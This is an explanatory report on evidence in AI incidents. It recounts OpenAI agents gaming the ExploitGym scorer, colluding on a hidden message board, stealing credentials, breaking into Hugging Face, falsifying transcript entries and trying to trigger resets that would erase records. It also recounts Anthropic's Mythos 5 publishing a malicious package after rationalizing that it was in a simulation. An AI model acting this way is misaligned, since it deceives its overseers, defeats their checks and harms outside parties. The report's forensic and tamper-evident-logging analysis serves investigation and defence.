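On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and brake but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

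After a serious crash, a Tesla of this kind packages video and sensor data, including a record of what Autopilot was doing. The car sends the package to Tesla's servers and then deletes its own copy. The plaintiffs wanted the data because it could show what Autopilot had detected before the crash.

The plaintiffs could look for the crash data themselves because the car's Autopilot computer had survived. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records where the file is, and the contents stay on the memory chip until something overwrites them. An expert can therefore copy the whole chip, including the parts the computer treats as empty, and search the copy. The plaintiffs' side brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking apart Tesla's computers, and he recovered the data. The computer also held evidence that the car had sent the data to Tesla shortly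 after the crash, and Tesla then found its own copy.

Tesla denied that it had hidden anything. Its lawyer Joel Smith told *The Washington Post* that the company had handled the data clumsily and had honestly believed that it did not have them. The recovered files show that the package reached Tesla, but not that the people who answered the plaintiffs' requests knew where it was. An honest failure is possible, since Anthropic's July search missed a set of the company's own transcripts even though it had good reason to want them found. But a company that had hidden the data would probably give the same explanation.

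Tesla argued at trial that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. It also asked for the verdict to be overturned or for a new trial, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had prejudiced the jury by suggesting that Tesla had concealed data. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request in February 2026.

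### Comparing the outside sources

| Source | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces, as on DseWiki | What the agents posted and when, in a form that anyone can check | Linking the posts to a company takes inference, and the agents' reasoning is missing |
| A victim's logs, as at Hugging Face and Wikimedia | What happened on the victim's machines | Many victims notice nothing until someone tells them, and the logs may not identify the attacker |
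| A device in someone else's hands, as with the Tesla | What the machine recorded, and whether it sent the data to the company | Someone must keep the device safe and find an expert who can read it before new data overwrite the old |
| Documents that authorities or a court can demand, as with Cruise | What people at the company knew, and when | The process is slow, and it reaches only documents that the company kept and that somebody thought to ask for |

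Only the last of these does much to establish what a company knew. The visits to DseWiki are a partial exception, but they identify a network, not a person. The first three can still reveal that a record exists, which makes it much harder for a company to say it has nothing to hand over. The Tesla plaintiffs could reject the company's answer because the car's computer showed that it had sent the data.

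These cases also differ greatly in speed. The wiki researchers found the posts about three months after the agents' first edit. California's regulator learned of the dragging within weeks, although the federal settlements took about a year. The jury in the Tesla case heard the evidence six years after the crash. Many computer records of an AI incident would be gone by then unless someone had deliberately saved them.

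The Tesla method will rarely work for AI agents. A crashed car ends up with the police, an insurer or its owner, while an agent runs in a data center on machines that the developer owns or rents. The nearest equivalent to the crashed car may be the records of the company that rents out the machines. Microsoft, for example, could presumably have looked up which customer was using the Azure addresses that edited DseWiki. That would have been far better evidence than the names the agents chose. Volunteers have no right to see those records, but a court could order Microsoft to produce them. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If that case reaches the exchange of evidence, the nonprofit could ask for internal messages as well as transcripts.

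## When AI agents have altered the records

OpenAI's agents falsified entries in some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, which would make the transcripts difficult to use as evidence in court. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August studying the attack. They had to work out what the agents had done and how far to trust the files that recorded it.

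### The attack

Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation with 898 tasks. Each task specifies a weakness in a program that the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks cannot be solved this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack came from that group.

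OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it let them install software from a shared internal server. Agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave each other messages on that server. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used this message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

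Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had found the flag in the intended way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because its transcript contained the evidence against it. They therefore looked for ways to alter their transcripts and for information about the scorer.

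They hoped to find some of that information on Hugging Face. On July 10 one agent collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed on the public internet. The next day agents used stolen access and previously unknown weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until July 19, when a security alert led the company to discover what they had been doing.

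OpenAI had already found an earlier version of the message board. Staff traced a June 27 alarm from a security tool to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the software server. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After heavy agent traffic crashed the server on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. This repair caused the first known loss of evidence in the case. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may survive, but METR saw none of them and had only one transcript from before the rebuild. For the rest of that period, METR had OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

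### What the agents falsified

METR found falsified entries in 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI model METR used to search for tampering missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other work, including one by the agent that had started the message board. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around half, but they used looser criteria that also included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

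The falsified entries that METR found are easy to recognize. In one case, the transcript alone is enough to show that something is wrong. The agent's command should have made the computer print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. The agent then remarked in its chain of thought that the fake had worked.

The agents shared their methods on the message board and improved them over about two days. At first they could only add false text to a real result, and they did not disguise a whole command until July 11. Even then they had to prepare the deception beforehand, and the preparations appear in the transcript. They also seem not to have manipulated their chains of thought. METR searched for agents planning to do this to fool the scorer and found none. It isn't sure why, since a scorer that read the transcripts could have read the reasoning too.

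Faking a new entry did not help an agent that was already "poisoned", because the old entry was still there. These agents wanted to change the existing records. Some edited or deleted the log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI stored those by a different mechanism. Several agents guessed this, and one tried anyway in case it helped.

A few agents also considered triggering resets of their machines to erase the record of what they had just done. The machines occasionally reset, and each reset wiped the most recent part of the transcript. METR saw no evidence that any agent had managed to trigger one by July 13, but the transcripts alone are poor evidence because a successful reset would have erased the attempt. The message board is more useful because messages survived the resets. They showed agents putting a lot of effort into triggering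 and predicting resets and repeatedly failing, which made METR fairly confident that none had succeeded.

### Checking one record against another

METR worked mainly with the transcripts and a copy of the message board. Each message should appear both on the board and in the transcript of the agent that posted it. The two records were on different systems, so an agent would have had to alter both to hide a message completely. But OpenAI supplied both records, so a match between them can't rule out that the company left something out of each. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

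This comparison changed the course of the investigation by showing that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. On its second visit, in early August, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could find the author of only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to the agents that wrote them.

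OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of these, but it found the falsified entries only while working with this larger set. If METR had accepted the first selection as complete, its report would probably have described a large hacking campaign with no successful tampering.

METR repeated the test on the larger set with 100 new messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to the responsible agent but not the action. It could not trace the remaining one. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, by the 5% standard applied earlier to Anthropic's search, the true share could be as low as about 95% for the agents and about 87% for the transcripts.

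These are percentages of messages, so an agent that posted constantly counts for far more than one that posted once, and an agent that only read the board doesn't count at all. The test would also miss any message an agent had deleted from the board, because deleted messages can't be sampled.

An investigator could look for deletions by checking the transcripts for messages that are missing from the board. METR compiled a list of messages from the transcripts for another purpose, and it contained about 110,000, far more than the board seems to have held. METR thinks most of the excess is messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long, and some of it is duplicates. The list is too rough to show whether anything was deleted. METR also searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages and found some, but none that succeeded.

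Agents could also have altered the board before it was copied. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered it in any important way, partly because they had little reason to, but METR had no transcripts from those last days to check.

### Reconstructing the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't recover all of these timestamps in the time available. Without them, METR could not have determined which agent invented a method and which agents copied it, or whether an agent joined the attack before or after reading about it.

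METR looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, such as when it checked its computer's clock or received a timestamped reply from a web server. METR then estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming they were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine actions in between, METR would estimate that the fifth happened at 10:05.

To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbors. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, and a time is easy to estimate when the next clock reading is moments away. METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Compared with those times, the clock readings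 were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates between them were accurate to within a few minutes.

An agent that can falsify a command's result could in principle also falsify a clock reading. METR discarded readings that conflicted with the start and end of the run or with the order of events, which would catch a crude fake. It also questioned surprising dates. When one act of tampering appeared to predate the message board, METR attributed this to an error in its own timeline or classification.

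Timestamps made it possible to check the records against each other in more detail. On the evening of July 9, one agent warned the others on the board to stop a risky tampering experiment because the volunteers had all gone silent. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. This evidence comes from a different record and fits the warning well, though it doesn't prove that the experiment caused the agents to stop.

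### Missing stretches and a compromised analyst

Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board, and some transcripts also appear to end too early. In three of the 100 sampled cases, the agent wrote the message between half an hour and three and a half hours after its transcript stopped. Two other messages came from one agent that had been reset. Resets also returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, and this agent noted in its reasoning that it could see messages it had written but did not remember sending.

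METR had only the stored text to study because it could not question or rerun the research model behind most of the attack. The text was far too long for three people to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

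GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied in its analysis, particularly since reading about agents colluding might have encouraged it to collude too. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident it would have noticed them.

Ordinary mistakes were a more definite problem. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of data. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The summary METR received did not make clear that this was deceptive.

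A model from another company would have had less of a conflict of interest, but it might have made just as many mistakes, and OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. If an analysis agent reports that a message appears at a certain point in a transcript, a person can check by opening the transcript, and METR checked many claims this way. But to confirm an agent's report that it searched 1,300 transcripts and found no successful deletion, a person would have to repeat the whole search. The evidence for the 96 falsified transcripts is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing worse happened.

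### How common is concealment?

Agents had hidden their actions before July, usually by much simpler means. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded what it was allowed to do and took some step to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

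The 57% figure describes only these cases and can't be generalized to all misconduct by agents. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were the most interesting among more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Companies shared the other two anonymously. The sample also excludes any incident that an agent hid so well that nobody noticed it. As in the Hugging Face investigation, an AI model helped assess the behavior of AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the severity of the incidents, including seven from the safety document that Anthropic published for that model.

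OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* disclosed six similar incidents on September 16. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlights one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The six incidents show that concealment was not limited to the swarm of agents on the message board, but OpenAI selected them itself, so they can't be used to estimate how often such things happen.

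Reports from ordinary users suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Common Dreams covered a study that used posts on X to identify nearly 700 incidents of apparent scheming by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026, with a sharp rise over the period. More people were probably using agents by the end of the period, and more of them may have known to look for deception, which could explain some of the rise. The posts also leave out any deception that users didn't notice.

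In most of these cases the agent misled somebody about what it had done but left the transcript alone. An investigator can uncover that kind of deception by reading the transcript, as with the false final report in the invented backup example. The July agents went further and put false entries in the transcript itself. Nobody has yet documented an agent successfully removing entries from a transcript.

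### What a partly false record can still prove

A transcript that contains a false entry can still be useful evidence. The agents had to prepare each deception where the transcript would record it, so an investigator can usually identify the point after which commands and results are suspect. The deception doesn't make earlier entries less reliable. After that point, the investigator can still use the chain of thought, which the agents apparently did not try to falsify, and anything that another record confirms.

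The evidence for the break-in hardly depends on the disputed transcripts, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and reported cutting off the intruders on July 13. The transcripts from that day contain messages from agents saying that their stolen credentials had stopped working. The two records could be wrong in the same way only if the agents had falsified their own logs to match those of a company that had just locked them out.

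Proving which agent did what is harder. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages with a secret key, so that others could verify that the messages came from the same author. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had announced keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages. Signatures can show that two messages have the same author, but not which run that author was. METR needed the transcripts to identify the run, and it traced nearly every message it tried to. If an agent falsified a command and never mentioned it on the board, the investigators might know that something happened at that moment but not what.

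The agents' teamwork made this much easier. They had to describe their tampering methods to share them, and dozens of other agents tested the methods and commented on the results. An agent working alone would have left its preparations and reasoning in a single transcript, with no other transcripts to compare it with.

Tampering most weakens claims that something did not happen. METR argues that the crude tests it saw were far less sophisticated than deception that leaves no trace, and that if agents had progressed from one to the other, it would expect to see some attempts of middling quality. It found none. This argument is reasonable for the period up to July 13, when the agents were still learning and METR had most of their transcripts. It is much weaker for the next six days, when agents gained far more control over OpenAI's systems. METR's agreed scope excluded those days, and the published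 account of them comes from OpenAI, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its key findings.

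## How records can be made to show tampering

METR could not rule out that an agent had changed OpenAI's stored transcripts. A company can make such changes detectable, but only if it prepares its records before anything goes wrong. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the hashing method is good, nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash or to work back from a hash to the file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file holds one line or an entire AI model.

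### Chaining the entries

If a company hashed each log entry separately, someone could delete an entry together with its hash and leave no gap. A chained log computes each hash from the entry and the hash before it:

$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$

Here $m_i$ is an entry, $h_i$ is its hash and $H$ is the hash method. Suppose a server logs how many files an agent deletes in each of four steps, and someone later changes the second entry from 30 to 0. A toy hash method adds each entry to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

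| Entry | Files deleted | Hash | Files deleted, after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 444 | 12 | 444 |
| 2 | 30 | 538 | 0 | 428 |
| 3 | 5 | 091 | 5 | 021 |
| 4 | 8 | 663 | 8 | 073 |

Every hash from entry 2 onward changes, although nobody touched entries 3 and 4. If the forger changes only the entry, anyone who recomputes its hash gets 428 and finds 538 in the log. Replacing 538 with 428 just moves the mismatch to entry 3. (The toy method would be useless in practice, because an entry of 1,030 gives the same hash as 30.)

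But the forger can replace all three hashes. The log then passes every check, because 428, 021 and 073 are the correct hashes for the false version. A hash chain alone offers little protection against anyone who controls the whole log.

Tampering is somewhat easier to detect if a log's hashes can only be computed with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested an agent log of this kind, and the checks detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. The simulated attacker did not have the key, but an agent with administrator access to the machine that writes the log could probably find it.

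In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain without a key. It detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in the log and missed only those at the last entry, which has no later hash to check it against. The simulated forger evidently did not recompute the later hashes, and one who did would have escaped detection every time.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

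A company can solve this problem by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside its control. In the example, an outsider who had written down 663 would see that the forged log ends in 073. Recording that one number makes a change to any of the four entries detectable without revealing anything about their contents.

The outsider could be a timestamping service, an auditor or a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It must be independent of the operator because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that stays within the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator. A company could even keep two complete, internally consistent logs and show them to different auditors. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, no check within a single log could detect this, but comparing the logs with publicly recorded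 hashes exposed the second version in all ten trials.

Once a company lodges a hash, changes to the entries it covers can be detected, but newer entries can be changed without detection until the next hash is lodged. If the company lodges one every ten minutes, the unprotected part of the log never covers more than ten minutes and covers five on average. An agent that takes 2,000 actions in 20 hours takes about 17 in ten minutes, so an intruder could rewrite at most about 17 of its entries without detection. For 1,200 such agents, roughly the number that used the message board at OpenAI, the maximum would be about 20,000 entries.

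Lodging a hash every ten minutes means lodging 52,560 a year. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, that would cost about $360,000 on the Ethereum blockchain but only about $120 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Lodging one every minute on the cheaper network would cost about $1,200 a year. The operator might still lodge a hash late when something has gone wrong, so someone outside has to notice the delay.

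### Keys that change over time

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect entries that a machine writes between contacts with outside systems. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the key to compute a code that authenticates the chain so far. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key.

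Suppose the machine deposits a hash at 10:00 and an intruder takes over the machine at 10:07. The intruder finds the current key but can't work out the earlier ones, because that would mean reversing a hash. So the intruder can delete the entries from 10:00 to 10:07 but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the others and discover that entries are missing. With an ordinary chain, the intruder could have rewritten the entries from those seven minutes.

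Nothing protects the entries written after 10:07, because the intruder controls what the machine records from then on. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge this, and say their method is interesting only where the machine has no constant, reliable connection to a trusted one. A machine with such a connection can send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. They mention an early version of this, in which Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log. AI developers' data centers presumably have good enough connections to send their log entries to a trusted machine.

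Changing the keys also doesn't stop a dishonest company from rewriting the log from the beginning if it has kept a copy of the first key.

### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

To check a chained log, an outsider needs all the entries between one lodged hash and the next. A contractor such as Irregular, whose logs cover several competing developers, would be reluctant to hand them over. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree instead.

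If the log has four entries, the program hashes each one. It then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and combines those two hashes into a single hash called the root, which the company lodges. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company shows the outsider entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The outsider can compute the root from these and compare it with the lodged one, and the company doesn't have to reveal the other three entries.

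Doubling the log adds only one hash to this proof. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach needed a 3 KB proof, where a chain might have required 800 MB. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged. But somebody has to ask for these proofs, because a company that knows nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught.

The proof also doesn't cover entries that the company chose not to show. Even if OpenAI had proved that each of the first 285 or so transcripts it gave METR was genuine, most of the relevant activity would still have been missing.

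### What this costs for AI agents

Few AI agents use any of these designs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

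The time and storage needed for tamper-evident records are a poor reason not to keep them. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues typically takes 48 millionths of a second and stores 512 bytes per action, with a longer pause at every hundredth action. Recording a run of 2,000 actions therefore takes less than a second and about one megabyte.

Other designs protect against tampering by different people. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a tree-shaped log for agents that run on a person's own computer. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, designed one for chatbot conversations, in which both the user and the provider sign the record.

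| Design | Measured cost | Tampering it resists | Tampering it does not resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action | Changes to entries covered by a lodged hash, and second versions of the log | Actions that bypass the recorder, and false entries after a break-in |
| Zhang | Under 1.3 thousandths of a second per action | Changes by an agent without administrator access | Someone with administrator access who rebuilds the whole tree |
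| Xing and colleagues | 0.9% more storage for 21 KB of text | Changes that the user or the provider makes alone | A false version that both of them sign |

Zhang's design would not have been enough at OpenAI in July, when agents gained administrator access. The double signature works because users and providers have different interests, but a company testing its own model is both user and provider.

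Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of their log, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to store it. Such a log would have recorded what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not the chain of thought that METR used to work out the agents' goals.

### Which model ran

Hashes can also identify the AI system itself. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and determine how the model responds. *Sentry* (2025) describes how to hash a large model's weights layer by layer and combine the results into one hash. The developer can publish that hash without revealing the model. An investigator would also want hashes of the agent's standing instructions and its tools, because changing either can change what the agent does.

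A hash of a model's weights becomes important when a developer withdraws the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If it ever lets investigators run that model, a hash filed in July would let them confirm that the weights are the same. The developer also has to keep the model, because a hash can't restore deleted weights.

Even slight retraining changes a model's hash completely, so an investigator can tell from the hashes that two models differ, but not how closely they are related. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) therefore looks in the weights for signs that one model was derived from another. With the method in *Atlas* (2025), developers sign hashes at each stage of a model's development, and an investigator can follow them from one version to the next. This works only if the developer signed the hashes during development.

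A log entry can also name the wrong model. *KNOX* (2026) and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) use protected hardware that hashes the weights and signs a statement linking them to a particular input and output. As long as the hardware is secure, the operator can't secretly switch models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a public list of approved hashes, so that an agency can't later claim it approved a different version.

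### False or missing from the start

None of these logs would have exposed the falsified entries at OpenAI. Those entries were already false when the system recorded them, so a chain would have preserved them unchanged.

Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain on a harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the transcript. They made the harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

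Records can be incomplete without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers had not modified, left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection, so the transcripts looked complete.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record outside the harness. It covers everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then looks for anything that appears in only one of the two records. With rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered transcripts. In a similar test, the best AI reader without the second record noticed about half the alterations.

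In a harder test, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it. Both records of the conversation then contained the false result, but the separate record of processes showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The July agents' trick was similar because the false result appeared in the text the model read. A record of the processes that actually ran should expose it if the agents can't reach that record.

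If the company is under suspicion, the second record must also be outside its control. Dai and colleagues compared their record with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. That check is not available when a company such as OpenAI runs its own model, because the company is also the provider. Dai and colleagues' tests also lasted at most seven minutes each, while the runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted at least about ten hours.

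A second record covers only the events that pass through it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. One email without a logged approval proves a violation if the approval log is complete for that period. To prove that no violation occurred, the firm needs an independent record of every such email, for instance from a mail server that all of them must pass through. If part of the approval log is lost, it may be impossible to tell whether the emails it covered were approved.

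### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain regulated products and listed uses such as hiring and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to guidance from the aai-institute, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems.

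These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer, published on EUR-Lex, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment did not rewrite the three articles on logs, but it allows the European Commission to relax the logging duties for products where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection.

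The Act does not require companies to hash their logs or lodge anything with an outsider, so a company could presumably comply with an ordinary log file it can edit. Zhao and colleagues also note that Article 12 does not say which records would settle a particular claim. The duties probably would not cover hacking tests inside an AI company, which are not among the listed uses. Even if they did, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in, which staff found in August.

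Keeping logs longer can conflict with privacy rules, because transcripts often contain personal information. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that permanently erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its check. Investigators could then establish that the agent took an action at a certain point and whether the system had allowed it, but could no longer read the details.

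The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies it supervises to keep the data and documents needed to check compliance. Such an order could stop routine deletion during an investigation, but it can't recover what a company deleted before the office knew there was anything to investigate.

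## What the model says about its own reasons

A company can have a complete transcript and still misread why an agent acted, because the model's explanation may be wrong. Anthropic made this mistake in July 2026, when it accepted its models' statements that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, it attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness instead.

Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's defenses against bots looked like those of the real internet. It wrote that publishing a malicious package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities and because the clocks showed a date in 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine. Anthropic described this reasoning in its July post and treated the conclusion as an honest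 mistake. It later came to doubt that the mistake was honest, largely by comparing what the model wrote during the run with what copies of it wrote in other circumstances.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic's researchers read each piece of the chain of thought alongside the action that followed it. They also questioned the models by cutting a transcript at a chosen step, adding a message from a human and letting the model reply, as if someone had interrupted the run. In the invented backup example, they could cut the transcript just before the agent deleted the folder and ask it whether anyone might still need the files.

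Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, at different points in the run and in different words, without earlier questions affecting later answers, which isn't possible with a human witness. But the answers show only what the model would have said if asked, and a question can raise a possibility that the model wasn't considering during the run. The wording also affects the answers. Anthropic often got a different kind of answer to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

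There was too much text to classify by hand, so language models classified most of it, and the researchers read the passages the models flagged. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between two conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will tend to be so in both.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it answered

In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during its run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly read only about 1% of them that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question of whether the system was real for the other 27%.

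Some of this gap has innocent explanations. The copies were asked whether the evidence was real, and the model was not asked during the run. That difference doesn't explain much, because when the model did address the question, it still treated the evidence as real less than 2% of the time. A stronger explanation is that the model was told in its original prompt that there was no internet access, which is a good reason to suspect a simulation. The copies had not seen that prompt.

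Even so, enough evidence should outweigh a prompt. Suppose the prompt made the model 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence was twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent pieces would bring the probability that the internet was real to about 91%, and this run had more than 1,800 actions. The pieces were not fully independent, since an elaborate simulation would produce many realistic results at once. But the model should at least have become less sure that it was in a simulation, and its answers moved the other way. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems:

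| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package (about action 70) | Up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | Around 60% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
| When it published the package (about action 1,400) | Near zero |
| After about action 1,690 | About 40%, settling at around 30% |

The late rise followed a compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. An earlier compaction, at about action 870, came just before the answers fell to near zero. A summary does not alter the outside world, so these changes suggest that the answers depended heavily on how the text given to the model described the situation.

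The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13% for an ordinary question). It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action than after other actions (13% against 17%), which Anthropic considers only weak evidence of rationalization.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, the model had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

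### Biased reasoning or a lie?

These results are good evidence of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets what it sees in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real system when it saw them separately, but during a task it explained them away, and did so more as the task went on.

To prove that the model consciously lied, an investigator would have to show that it believed the systems were real and wrote that they weren't in order to mislead someone. The 88% figure is the closest evidence to that. Anthropic thinks it suggests that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful. But a model can acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems while thinking that they probably won't, and going ahead on that basis is reckless rather than dishonest.

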